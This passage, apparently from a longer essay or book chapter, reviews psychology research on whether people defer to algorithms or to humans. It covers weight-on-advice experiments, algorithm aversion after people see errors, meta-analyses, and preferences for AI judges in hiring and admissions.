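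The case only partly fits Porter's prediction. Post Office investigators suspected the managers, but the presumption applied no matter how honest a manager seemed. Misra's jury also heard a Fujitsu engineer defend the system, so its verdict may have reflected trust in him as well as in the computer. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to reform the presumption.

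## The same number labelled as an algorithm's or a person's

The Horizon verdicts cannot show how much the word "computer" mattered, because the computer's records and the managers' denials were different claims. By the 1990s, researchers were testing the effect of the source alone by attributing the same advice to either a machine or a person.

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people the same arguments, labelled as coming from either a human adviser or an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Participants rated expert systems as more objective and rational than human advisers. According to a later summary by Logg and colleagues, they also agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from the expert system. But the ratings do not show whether participants took "objective" to mean impartial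 or merely impersonal.

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) found that 36 of 71 participants agreed with an expert system's incorrect advice every time, while the other 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead. But their deference may have had little to do with the advice coming from a machine. People who make little effort might accept a person's wrong advice just as readily, and a comparison between those who always agreed and those who didn't cannot rule that out.

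### How far a number moves people

An argument can persuade people by its reasons, whereas a bare number gives them nothing to check. Logg and colleagues therefore used numbers. In most of their experiments, published in 2019, each participant made an estimate, saw a piece of advice and then estimated again. *Weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

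weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 180 pounds. She then reads advice that he weighs 163 pounds and changes her estimate to 172. She has moved 8 of a possible 17 pounds, so her weight on advice is 8 ÷ 17, or 0.47. She would have scored 0 by ignoring the advice and 1 by adopting it. Because the measure is a proportion, someone who moved only from 165 to 164 would get a higher score, 0.50.

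Earlier research had found that people usually give another person's advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. They would generally be more accurate if they averaged one randomly chosen person's advice with their own estimate, which means giving it a weight of 0.50.

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, and all of them received the advice "163 pounds". This was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, and was only a pound too low. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the label mentioned an algorithm, and 30% when it mentioned only other people. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.42). At those averages, someone who first guessed 180 pounds would finish at about 172 with the algorithm label and 175 with the human one. Participants' confidence in their answers rose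 by about 9 points on a 100-point scale with the algorithm label and about 4 with the human one.

The next two experiments used less obviously mathematical tasks. In one, 215 people predicted where ten songs would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100 chart. In the other, 286 people played matchmaker. They read a description of a man or woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a possible date, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The algorithm label increased the weight on advice in both, as it did in two later experiments on visual estimates:

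| What participants estimated | Algorithm label | Human label | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | An algorithm's calculations from past participants' estimates | The average of past participants' estimates | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | An algorithm | The combined estimates of 275 people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | An algorithm | The estimate of 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
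| A man's weight (university sample) | An algorithm | Another participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate | An algorithm using 314 people's estimates | One person picked at random from 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Specialists did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement and decision making, and offered a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's. Professors and other senior researchers were no more accurate than graduate students.

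The preference also appeared when people chose their own adviser. In a separate group from the university sample, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant before seeing any advice.

### One's own estimate and the professionals

People often have to choose between a machine's answer and their own, rather than another person's. In another experiment, 403 people were asked to estimate where an American state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before estimating, they chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose a statistical model's, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own.

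Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people trusted their own future estimate more than other participants trusted a stranger's. Logg and colleagues therefore suggested that some earlier findings of algorithm aversion partly reflected people's high opinion of themselves. Most participants still preferred the model's estimate to their own, although they had been given a reason to think the model competent, having read that it was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts".

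The effect was different among people who forecast for a living. In 2016, 70 national security professionals, most of them working for the US government, made the same four judgements as 301 members of the public. They estimated the man's weight and the chances of three events, including Britain starting the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and this made their forecasts less accurate. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were worse than the public's.

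The professionals dismissed human advice too, which left little room for a difference between the labels, so this result may not show that experts distrust algorithms in particular. They also differed from the public in ways other than their work. They were older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men.

### What the labels told people

The "algorithm" behind the advice in the table was an average of human guesses. Averaging is a procedure, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully describe the same number as an algorithm's output or a group's estimate. In the first experiment, they even told participants in the algorithm label that it used past participants' estimates. Anyone who read the label carefully could tell that the number came from people's opinions, yet the number still had more influence with this label than when it was described as a group's estimate.

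The participants may have assumed that the algorithm did something cleverer than averaging, such as throwing out silly guesses. The human labels gave them less reason to assume this. It seems to have made little difference whether the human label described a crowd or a single person, even though a crowd's average is usually much more accurate. The gap between the algorithm and human labels was 0.15 in both experiments with the photograph of the man, though this comparison is loose because one experiment recruited people online and the other through a university.

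The experiment in the last row of the table is easier to interpret because its labels described sources of different quality. Its 671 participants had good reason to prefer the algorithm, which used 314 people's estimates instead of one. By the researchers' standard, they should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, giving it a weight of 1. They gave it a weight of only 0.34, so by that standard they deferred too little.

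People could defer in these experiments without believing that machines are impartial. The tenant might suspect her friend of siding with landlords, but a stranger guessing a man's weight has no reason to push the number up or down, and neither do 275 people predicting the rank of an Ed Sheeran song. An algorithm's lack of motives gives it little advantage over them. The experiments show that a label can increase deference, but they are poor tests of whether apparent neutrality causes it.

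Beliefs about accuracy or calculation explain the results better. The larger rise in confidence suggests that participants thought the algorithm was more likely to be right. People who were more comfortable with numbers also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, but not to the human advice. This fits a belief in the value of calculation, though the correlation was modest and came from one experiment. The two beliefs are hard to separate, since people may value a calculation because they expect it to be accurate.

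### What people think an algorithm does

Logg and colleagues asked 226 students and experiment participants to define "algorithm". Of their answers, 42 per cent described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, 26 per cent a step-by-step procedure, and 14 per cent a logical rule or formula. One person wrote that an algorithm should give the same result for the same input "exactly and consistently". These definitions match the idea of an impersonal rule quite well, but none of the main categories was about fairness or not taking sides.

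The researchers proposed the term *theory of machine* for people's beliefs about how algorithms and humans differ in the information they use, how they process it and what they produce. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments on such beliefs. The 2,664 participants predicted how a human judge and a computer judge would decide a case, rather than receiving advice.

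In the early experiments, participants considered a case in which the Blue Bus Company was on trial because a bus had killed a woman's dog. Some evidence came from witnesses, such as one who was right 85 per cent of the time and blamed a blue bus. Other evidence was purely statistical, such as the company's 85 per cent share of the buses in the area. People are usually more willing to convict on a witness's word than on a statistic, even when both make guilt seem equally likely.

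Participants expected the computer to convict more readily than the human judge, whether the evidence came from a witness or a statistic. In one experiment, they rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.3 out of 7 for the computer and 4.6 for the human. A later experiment involved a taxi that had either injured a woman or taken an injured woman to hospital. Participants expected the computer to be more willing than the human to punish the taxi company in the first case and to reward it in the second, with a larger gap for punishment. They also expected the type of evidence to matter to the human judge but not to the computer. That last difference disappeared when participants saw cartoon pictures of the judges.

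People in these experiments seem to have imagined a machine that acts on a number without the doubts that would hold a person back. Deciding this way is impersonal, but not necessarily fair or accurate. It could make people want a machine's advice when guessing a weight, where hesitation doesn't help, but not in a trial, where a defendant might want a judge who hesitates.

English and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people were about equally willing to take financial advice from a computer or a person, but much preferred a person's advice about dating. This seems to contradict the matchmaking result, but the tasks were slightly different. The matchmakers were predicting somebody else's ratings, which has a right answer, and nobody asked them whose advice they preferred. People can say they prefer one kind of advice without giving it more weight, as Himmelstein and Budescu's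 forecasters did.

### Counting a crowd

If people defer to an algorithm because they think it more capable, their preference for it over a person should grow as a task gets harder for humans. A stranger's motives would not change with difficulty. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments that varied the difficulty, with about 1,500 people.

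Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The true number ranged from 15 to 5,000, and the easy pictures were enlarged corners of the hard ones. The advice was labelled as coming either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's rather than a person's, and this gap was nearly 0.04 wider for hard pictures than for easy ones. In the second, where every participant saw both labels, the algorithm label made no clear difference for easy pictures but still increased the weight given to advice for hard ones. The difference in the gap between hard and easy pictures was almost the same size in all three experiments.

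This is better evidence for a belief in the algorithm's competence than the original experiments provided, and the human label was a demanding comparison because it described a very large crowd. But "trained on 5000 images" is also a claim about competence, and the result might be particular to counting, a task that people may already associate with machines. In their own first experiment, Logg and colleagues had found no link between how hard participants thought the task was and how much they used the advice, but they used only one photograph and did not vary the difficulty.

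In the third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than the good advice, and the drop was a little larger with the algorithm label (more than 0.14) than with the crowd label (0.11). Nobody had told them which advice was wrong, so they must have noticed that some numbers looked implausible. They still gave the doubled numbers more weight when these were labelled as an algorithm's rather than a crowd's, though the algorithm label's advantage was smaller than it was for correct numbers.

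### Physicians reading X-rays

A label can also state that the two sources are equally competent. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used such labels with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was accurate in six cases and wrong in two.

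Half of the physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained AI model, and the rest read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field".

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ reliably. The label did not affect how often either group reached the correct diagnosis, so the radiologists followed the AI-labelled advice about as often even though they rated it lower.

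Physicians often followed the advice. Both groups were far more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong. About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in both cases where they received one. Physicians may therefore have deferred heavily to both sources, despite the lack of a label effect.

The experiment had no group without advice, so some of these physicians might have made the same mistakes alone. The researchers also recorded only whether a physician accepted the diagnosis, which is less precise than measuring weight on advice. Unlike a bare number, the advice came with findings that physicians could check against the image, so they may sometimes have agreed because the findings persuaded them.

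The algorithm's advantage disappeared here, as we would expect if it depended on people believing the algorithm was more competent. But Gaube and colleagues did not compare these labels with ones that didn't mention competence, so the difference from the earlier results could also come from the physicians' training or the task.

### Advice from language models

By January 2025, the evidence for algorithm appreciation looked less clear. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments that had found appreciation, aversion or neither. It concluded that people use advice from chatbots and other algorithms, but that recent evidence showed no difference between artificial and human advisers in how much people use their advice.

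Newer experiments have still found that people give more weight to advice from machines than from ordinary people. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (2024, revised February 2026), Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written. GPT-2, an older language model, had generated the rest. The students gave more weight to estimates from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, than to those of other students. ChatGPT's advice had more influence than that of linguistics experts in the main experiment, but less in a later one. Its advice was also better than the students', so the source label was not the only difference. Participants might reasonably have expected one language model to be good at recognising another's writing.

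People can also keep believing in a machine's skill when it performs poorly. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) had people bid for share-price forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or students. The algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate of the three, but participants bid the most for them. They also relied on them as heavily as on the analysts' forecasts and more heavily than on the students'. The researchers suspected that their detailed description had made the algorithm sound too impressive. In a second experiment, however, detailed descriptions did not significantly raise the bids, so participants apparently already had a high opinion of algorithms.

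That opinion may depend on which word the label uses. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked language models, instead of people, to rate their trust in different sources. Every model rated humans above algorithms. They also rated an "expert algorithm" above a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" (one built on a large language model) below it. Language models learn from what people write, so their ratings may reflect common attitudes, but they are not evidence of how people act. They are a reason to check whether results for the word "algorithm" in 2019 also hold for "AI chatbot" now.

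*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after a whole conversation with a chatbot, one with another person, or no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, much as Dijkstra's participants had rated expert systems 28 years earlier, but also more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The chatbots shared more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations, so the ratings reflect what they wrote as well as the fact that they were chatbots. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so neither kind of adviser had a measurable effect. Participants may have had firm views about giving that a short conversation was unlikely to change.

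## Forecasters who watch an algorithm make mistakes

Most of the people who gave extra weight to an algorithm's number never learned whether it was right, but someone who uses the same system for months eventually sees it fail.

Psychologists already knew that people could reject a formula's answer even when it was the better one. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human judges with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as students' grades and parole violations. The formulas did better overall, and in 2000 Grove and his colleagues estimated that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

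Many clinicians still would not give up their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues list the objections that Meehl and others recorded: formulas dehumanise people, ignore what is individual about a case and leave out anything that can't be expressed in numbers. Some critics also thought it unethical to let a formula make an important decision. These clinicians saw impersonality as a fault. But most writing about their resistance relied on anecdotes, and nobody had established when people accept or reject a formula.

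### Betting on the model

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended on whether they had seen it make mistakes. A driver who takes a bad detour on a hunch will probably trust the next hunch, but may stop using a satnav that chose the same detour.

For their first experiment, published in 2015, they had 361 people play admissions officers at a business school. The participants read the records of real past applicants, including test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how each had later ranked among classmates in grades, reputation and career. A statistical model used the same information to predict each applicant's rank.

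Three of the four groups began with 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answer after each. One group made its own forecasts, another watched the model's, and the third did both. The fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. A later experiment repeated the design online with 1,036 people, who predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers.

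Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who chose the model in each group:

| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model (business students) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
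| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

In both tasks, most people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on the model rather than on themselves. Seeing it perform lowered that share by about 40 percentage points in the first task and 15 in the second. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not make people less willing to bet on themselves.

Avoiding the model cost participants money. Its forecasts of students' ranks were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for participants' own forecasts, and would have earned them $1.78 rather than $1.38. In the airline task, participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, at 8.3 ranks compared with 4.3.

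Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of practice forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better than the human. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, and could have been due to chance in the fourth.

### A finding that became a slogan

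Researchers often cite this paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues objected in a footnote that the experiments tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected two dozen definitions of algorithm aversion from the literature. Several of these definitions don't mention errors, and one 2020 paper cites Dietvorst and colleagues for the claim that people prefer human advice when they have the choice.

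The term "algorithm aversion" is used inconsistently, partly because of the original paper. Its title refers to people who have seen algorithms err, but its summary applies the term to any forecaster who chooses a human over a better algorithm. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) extends the term further, to "softer" cases in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better.

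If people distrusted machines in general, the tenant asking about her deposit would doubt the chatbot's first answer. If they lose trust in a machine only after seeing it fail, she would believe the chatbot until she noticed a mistake. Participants in these experiments saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, but a tenant who accepts a chatbot's account of the law may never learn that it was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors.

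### Why an error counts for more against a machine

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so a machine's mistake shocks them, while a person's doesn't surprise them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people often credit algorithms with near-perfect performance and lose trust in them faster than in people after an error, even a minor one.

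The airline experiment only partly supports the explanation. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. They expected to place 17 exactly right themselves, but participants placed about 2, so they overrated themselves by an even larger factor. After practice, people who had watched the model roughly halved their estimate for it, and people who had made their own forecasts halved their estimate for themselves. But confidence in the model fell by about a third of a point on a five-point scale among people who saw it perform, while people's confidence in themselves hardly changed after they saw their own mistakes.

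The results for the group that saw both are the hardest to explain. Its members still expected the model to get about 16 states exactly right and themselves about 9, yet 149 of the 255 bet on themselves. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect can explain why they lost confidence in it, but not why most bet on themselves when the group, on average, expected the model to do better.

Beliefs about learning may partly explain this reaction. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. People were less averse to an algorithm when told it could learn. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch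 Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. Their reliance differed once they had become familiar with advisers that made mistakes, but showing that an adviser could learn offset this difference.

On this account, believing that a machine follows a rule can either raise or lower a person's trust in it. If the tenant thinks a chatbot applies the same rule to everyone, she has a reason to trust its first answer. Once she finds that answer wrong, the same belief gives her a reason to expect the error again.

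Participants were right that the model would not improve during the experiment, but they may have overestimated how much they themselves would. In the business-school task, the average human error was 26.7 percentiles in practice and 26.6 in the paid round. The comparison is rough because the practice figure covers only the group that saw both sets of forecasts, but it shows no sign that practice helped.

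### Pride, pay and reputation

Like Logg and colleagues, Jason Collins suggests in his web chapter on algorithm aversion that some of the aversion is only a preference for one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues had tested this with 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. These participants bet on the model more often than people who chose between the model and themselves, so attachment to one's own judgement matters. But seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, which attachment to their own judgement cannot explain.

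Overconfidence also makes people less likely to choose a model. In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. The easier target made them more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model, but their confidence in the model stayed about the same. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* suggests that repeated decisions with clear feedback and money at stake could teach people to judge their own ability better. A more direct remedy is to show them how accurate each kind of forecast has been. Harvey and De Baets found that this guidance could eliminate the effects of feedback.

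Employees have a further motive for overruling algorithms. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) mathematically models a worker who has an algorithm's forecast and some information of their own. A worker who never overrules the algorithm will struggle to justify their job, so they sometimes overrule it even when it is more likely to be right. This could explain some of the resistance in hospitals and forecasting departments, but it does not fit the experiments well, since the participants had no job to protect.

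People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly because relying on a human is still the convention. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) examined this possibility in two studies with 1,199 people. If convention is a cause, people should become less harsh as using algorithms becomes ordinary.

Evidence for the basic effect is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the airline experiment twice because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results, and the larger second run confirmed the effect. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) followed 87 people through a series of forecasts that included bad advice from an otherwise good adviser, and did not find the expected aversion. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

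### A little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers looked for a way to get people to use an imperfect model. They asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and told all of them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Thirty-two per cent of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

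How far people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose a model they could not adjust. When they could adjust it, 71 per cent chose it whether the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent did with a limit of 2. On average, those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5, and those with a limit of 2 by 1.3. Because their answers stayed close to the model's, they made smaller errors than people who had faced the all-or-nothing choice.

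Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also changed how people reacted to mistakes. In a further experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how far off the forecasts had been. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied and less confident, but those who could adjust them did not. For the next round, 30 per cent of those who could adjust the forecasts chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

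Later researchers have mostly confirmed the finding. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports a successful replication and adds that changing an algorithm's output helps more than influencing its input. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in their own *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, had trouble reproducing the original result and confirmed it only in part. In their experiments, letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not.

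These results weigh against the idea that people value a machine's answer because no human judgement has touched it. If that were the main attraction, letting people adjust the answer should not have made them more likely to choose the model, yet in the first experiment the share choosing it more than doubled. But the participants were making the adjustments themselves, and they might have felt differently about a model that a stranger had adjusted, particularly one with something to gain.

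### The kind of task

All these tasks had a right answer that a formula could plausibly estimate. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann showed that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks they consider subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks they consider objective, such as analysing data. When the researchers presented a task as more objective, trust in algorithms rose. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) relates the reluctance to a belief that algorithms overlook individual circumstances, an objection Meehl's critics had also raised. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Castelo and colleagues found that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended more on how well they thought it worked than on how uneasy it made them.

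Longoni and Cian (2022) found a similar division in shopping, which they called the "word-of-machine" effect. People believed that an AI was better than a person at judging practical qualities and worse at judging enjoyable ones. They therefore preferred an AI's recommendation when usefulness mattered most to them, and a person's when enjoyment did. Even when usefulness mattered most, they preferred a person's recommendation if it had to match someone's unique tastes.

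Both papers are about perceived skill. A shopper who ignores an AI's advice on perfume may think the AI is neutral but doubt its ability to assess scents.

The stakes also affect whether people choose an algorithm. Filiz and colleagues asked German students to imagine running a business and to choose either an algorithm that succeeded 70 per cent of the time or human experts who succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Students earned €4 for a success, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average. The odds and pay were the same for everyone, but some students were deciding about driverless cars, medical scans or criminal case files, and others about dating, recipes or weather forecasts. The more serious the consequences, the more often students chose the experts, even though they knew the experts failed more often. Nobody watched the algorithm fail, so their reluctance to use it had a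 different source from the reluctance in the forecasting experiments. The students may have wanted someone who could take responsibility, but the experiment did not test that.

### Three attempts at an average

By 2025, researchers had run enough experiments for three large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than humans in each situation and whether the task seemed to need personal treatment. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of forecasting a product's sales. People resisted AI for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it does at least as well as doctors, because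 they wanted someone to consider their particular case.

The averages below come from a supplementary analysis that split the studies at the median rating on each question. A positive *d* means people preferred AI. The last column gives the range predicted to contain the results of four out of five new studies.

| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average *d* | Expected range |
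|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

The ranges are so wide that a new study could easily find a mild preference for humans even in the situations most favourable to AI, so the two ratings leave much unexplained. They still did better than ratings of how analytical or emotional a situation was, which did not significantly predict a preference for AI. That result counts somewhat against explaining the findings by a simple contrast between analytical and emotional tasks.

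Qin and colleagues' framework treats impersonality mainly as a possible drawback, a lack of attention to the individual, and does not center on whether people thought the AI was impartial. The newest article in their analysis is from 2022, so it provides little evidence about the kind of chatbots people use now.

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) studied consumers' responses to AI and how they changed over time. They combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, the median rating for AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of the ratings for humans. Responses were most negative for robots and less negative for AI assistants or plain algorithms. They were also more negative in transport and public safety than in business.

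The aversion shrank over the two decades the studies covered and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, and the researchers concluded that some of the apparent resistance came from how experimenters had studied it. The trend doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, because newer experiments used different participants and often different technology.

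Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from 287 results and more than 119,000 people. They found "a small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI, which depended on features such as how capable the AI was, how humanlike it seemed, and whether it gave advice or carried out the task itself. The three teams probably drew on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

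None of these averages measures the label effect. In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance includes favourable beliefs, comfort, willingness to use an AI and the decision to use one. Qin and colleagues' analysis includes studies of restaurant service, self-driving cars and job interviews as well as advice. A preference for a human waiter doesn't show whether a diner would rather take wine advice from a person or an AI.

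Combining such measures can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that in one experiment people say whom they would rather consult, and they prefer humans (*d* = −0.6). In another, everyone gets identical advice, and it has more influence when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm (*d* = 0.4, about what Logg and colleagues found in their first experiment). The simple average is −0.1, which looks like slight aversion to algorithms, even though the label increased influence in the only experiment that measured it. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang is closer to the question of influence because it dealt specifically with persuasion by AI and human communicators.

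## Hiring and admissions decided by a machine seen as impartial

Studies of hiring, lending and university admissions test more directly whether people value a machine's apparent lack of motives, because a human decision-maker, such as a hiring manager, may well have favourites. Experiments on guessing a man's weight could not show this, since a stranger making the guess has no reason to favour anyone. However, the hiring, lending and admissions studies measure who people think should make a decision, not whose claims they believe.

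### An impartial judge that most people turned down

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would use personal judgement to decide whom to hire. At the other, an AI program would decide from large amounts of data. Participants rated which they thought would be more impartial on a slider from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI). The average rating was 4.18 (*d* = 0.81), but 76.7 per cent still wanted the manager to decide whether to hire them.

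They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One participant explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Among the minority who chose the AI, 93 per cent did so because they thought it was less biased.

An early draft of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 2,090 Americans. In the survey, 75.5 per cent said they would not apply for a job if a computer program scored and ranked the applicants. Among those who would apply, the most common reason given was that the program would be fairer or less biased. Fewer than 2 per cent of those who would not apply mentioned concern about fairness or bias.

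### Bias for and against the applicant

Claudy and colleagues then asked 369 people to choose between a biased official and an AI program in four situations: getting a job, keeping a job, getting into university and getting a loan. The university's admissions officer, for example, wanted the best students who also fitted certain categories of race, gender, age or social class. Some participants read that they had the characteristics the officer preferred, others that they lacked them, and others that they didn't know whether they had them.

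In another experiment, 318 people imagined being a shop manager who was applying to a department store. They could choose either the store's manager or an AI to interview them and make the decision. Some imagined working for a prestigious shop and having the respect of their industry, while others imagined working for an insignificant one and having people look down on them.

| The human alternative | Chose the AI |
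|---|---|
| Hiring manager, no bias mentioned | 23% |
| Official biased in the participant's favour | 37% |
| Official biased in an unknown direction | 63% |
| Official biased against the participant | 81% |
| Store manager, when the industry respected the participant | 19% |
| Store manager, when the industry looked down on the participant | 41% |

People can think a judge impartial without wanting that judge. The officials were biased in every group, but more than twice as many people chose the program when the bias would hurt them as when it would help. Self-interest was not the only consideration, since 37 per cent gave up an official who favoured them, but they risked little because no real job or loan depended on the choice. Participants who didn't know the direction of the bias had no obvious advantage to protect, and most of them chose the program. They may have valued fairness for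 its own sake, or feared a hostile official more than they hoped for a friendly one.

These choices do not show that people assume machines are impartial, because participants had read that the program "shows no preferences for demographic characteristics" and that no human would have any input. They also knew that the alternative was biased, and they might have preferred a fair person to a biased one just as strongly.

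The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an online exercise in which nearly 250 people applied for a role and learned whether they had got it. The researchers concluded that applicants will not believe an employer who says its AI is unbiased, and may even resent the attempt to reassure them.

Participants in the department-store experiment were not told that the AI was fair, and a majority never favoured the AI. Only the experiment with the biased officials reversed the usual preference for human judges, although Claudy and colleagues summarise their results as a reversal.

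The rise from 19 to 41 per cent also has more than one possible explanation. Participants who imagined the lowly job said impartiality mattered somewhat more to their choice (4.03 out of 5, versus 3.74). But they also felt less qualified and experienced than the other candidates, and an impartial judge does not help a weaker candidate. Some may have found a machine less embarrassing to face.

### Who wants a rule

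The department-store result fits the prediction, suggested by Porter's history, that impersonal rules gain support where people distrust the human judge. In the experiment with the biased officials, however, most people kept an official they knew to be unfair if the unfairness helped them, so the demand for a rule came mainly from people who expected to lose without one. Likewise, the railway and electricity companies challenged the Corps of Engineers' figures because its projects threatened their business.

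Thinking about human bias can make AI look better. In a study reported in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, researchers asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely human recruiters and AI were to discriminate against them. The half who considered the human recruiters first judged AI more favourably, although they had learned nothing new about it. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that officials could win support for a system by dwelling on human failings instead of showing that the system is fair.

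### Sharing out real money

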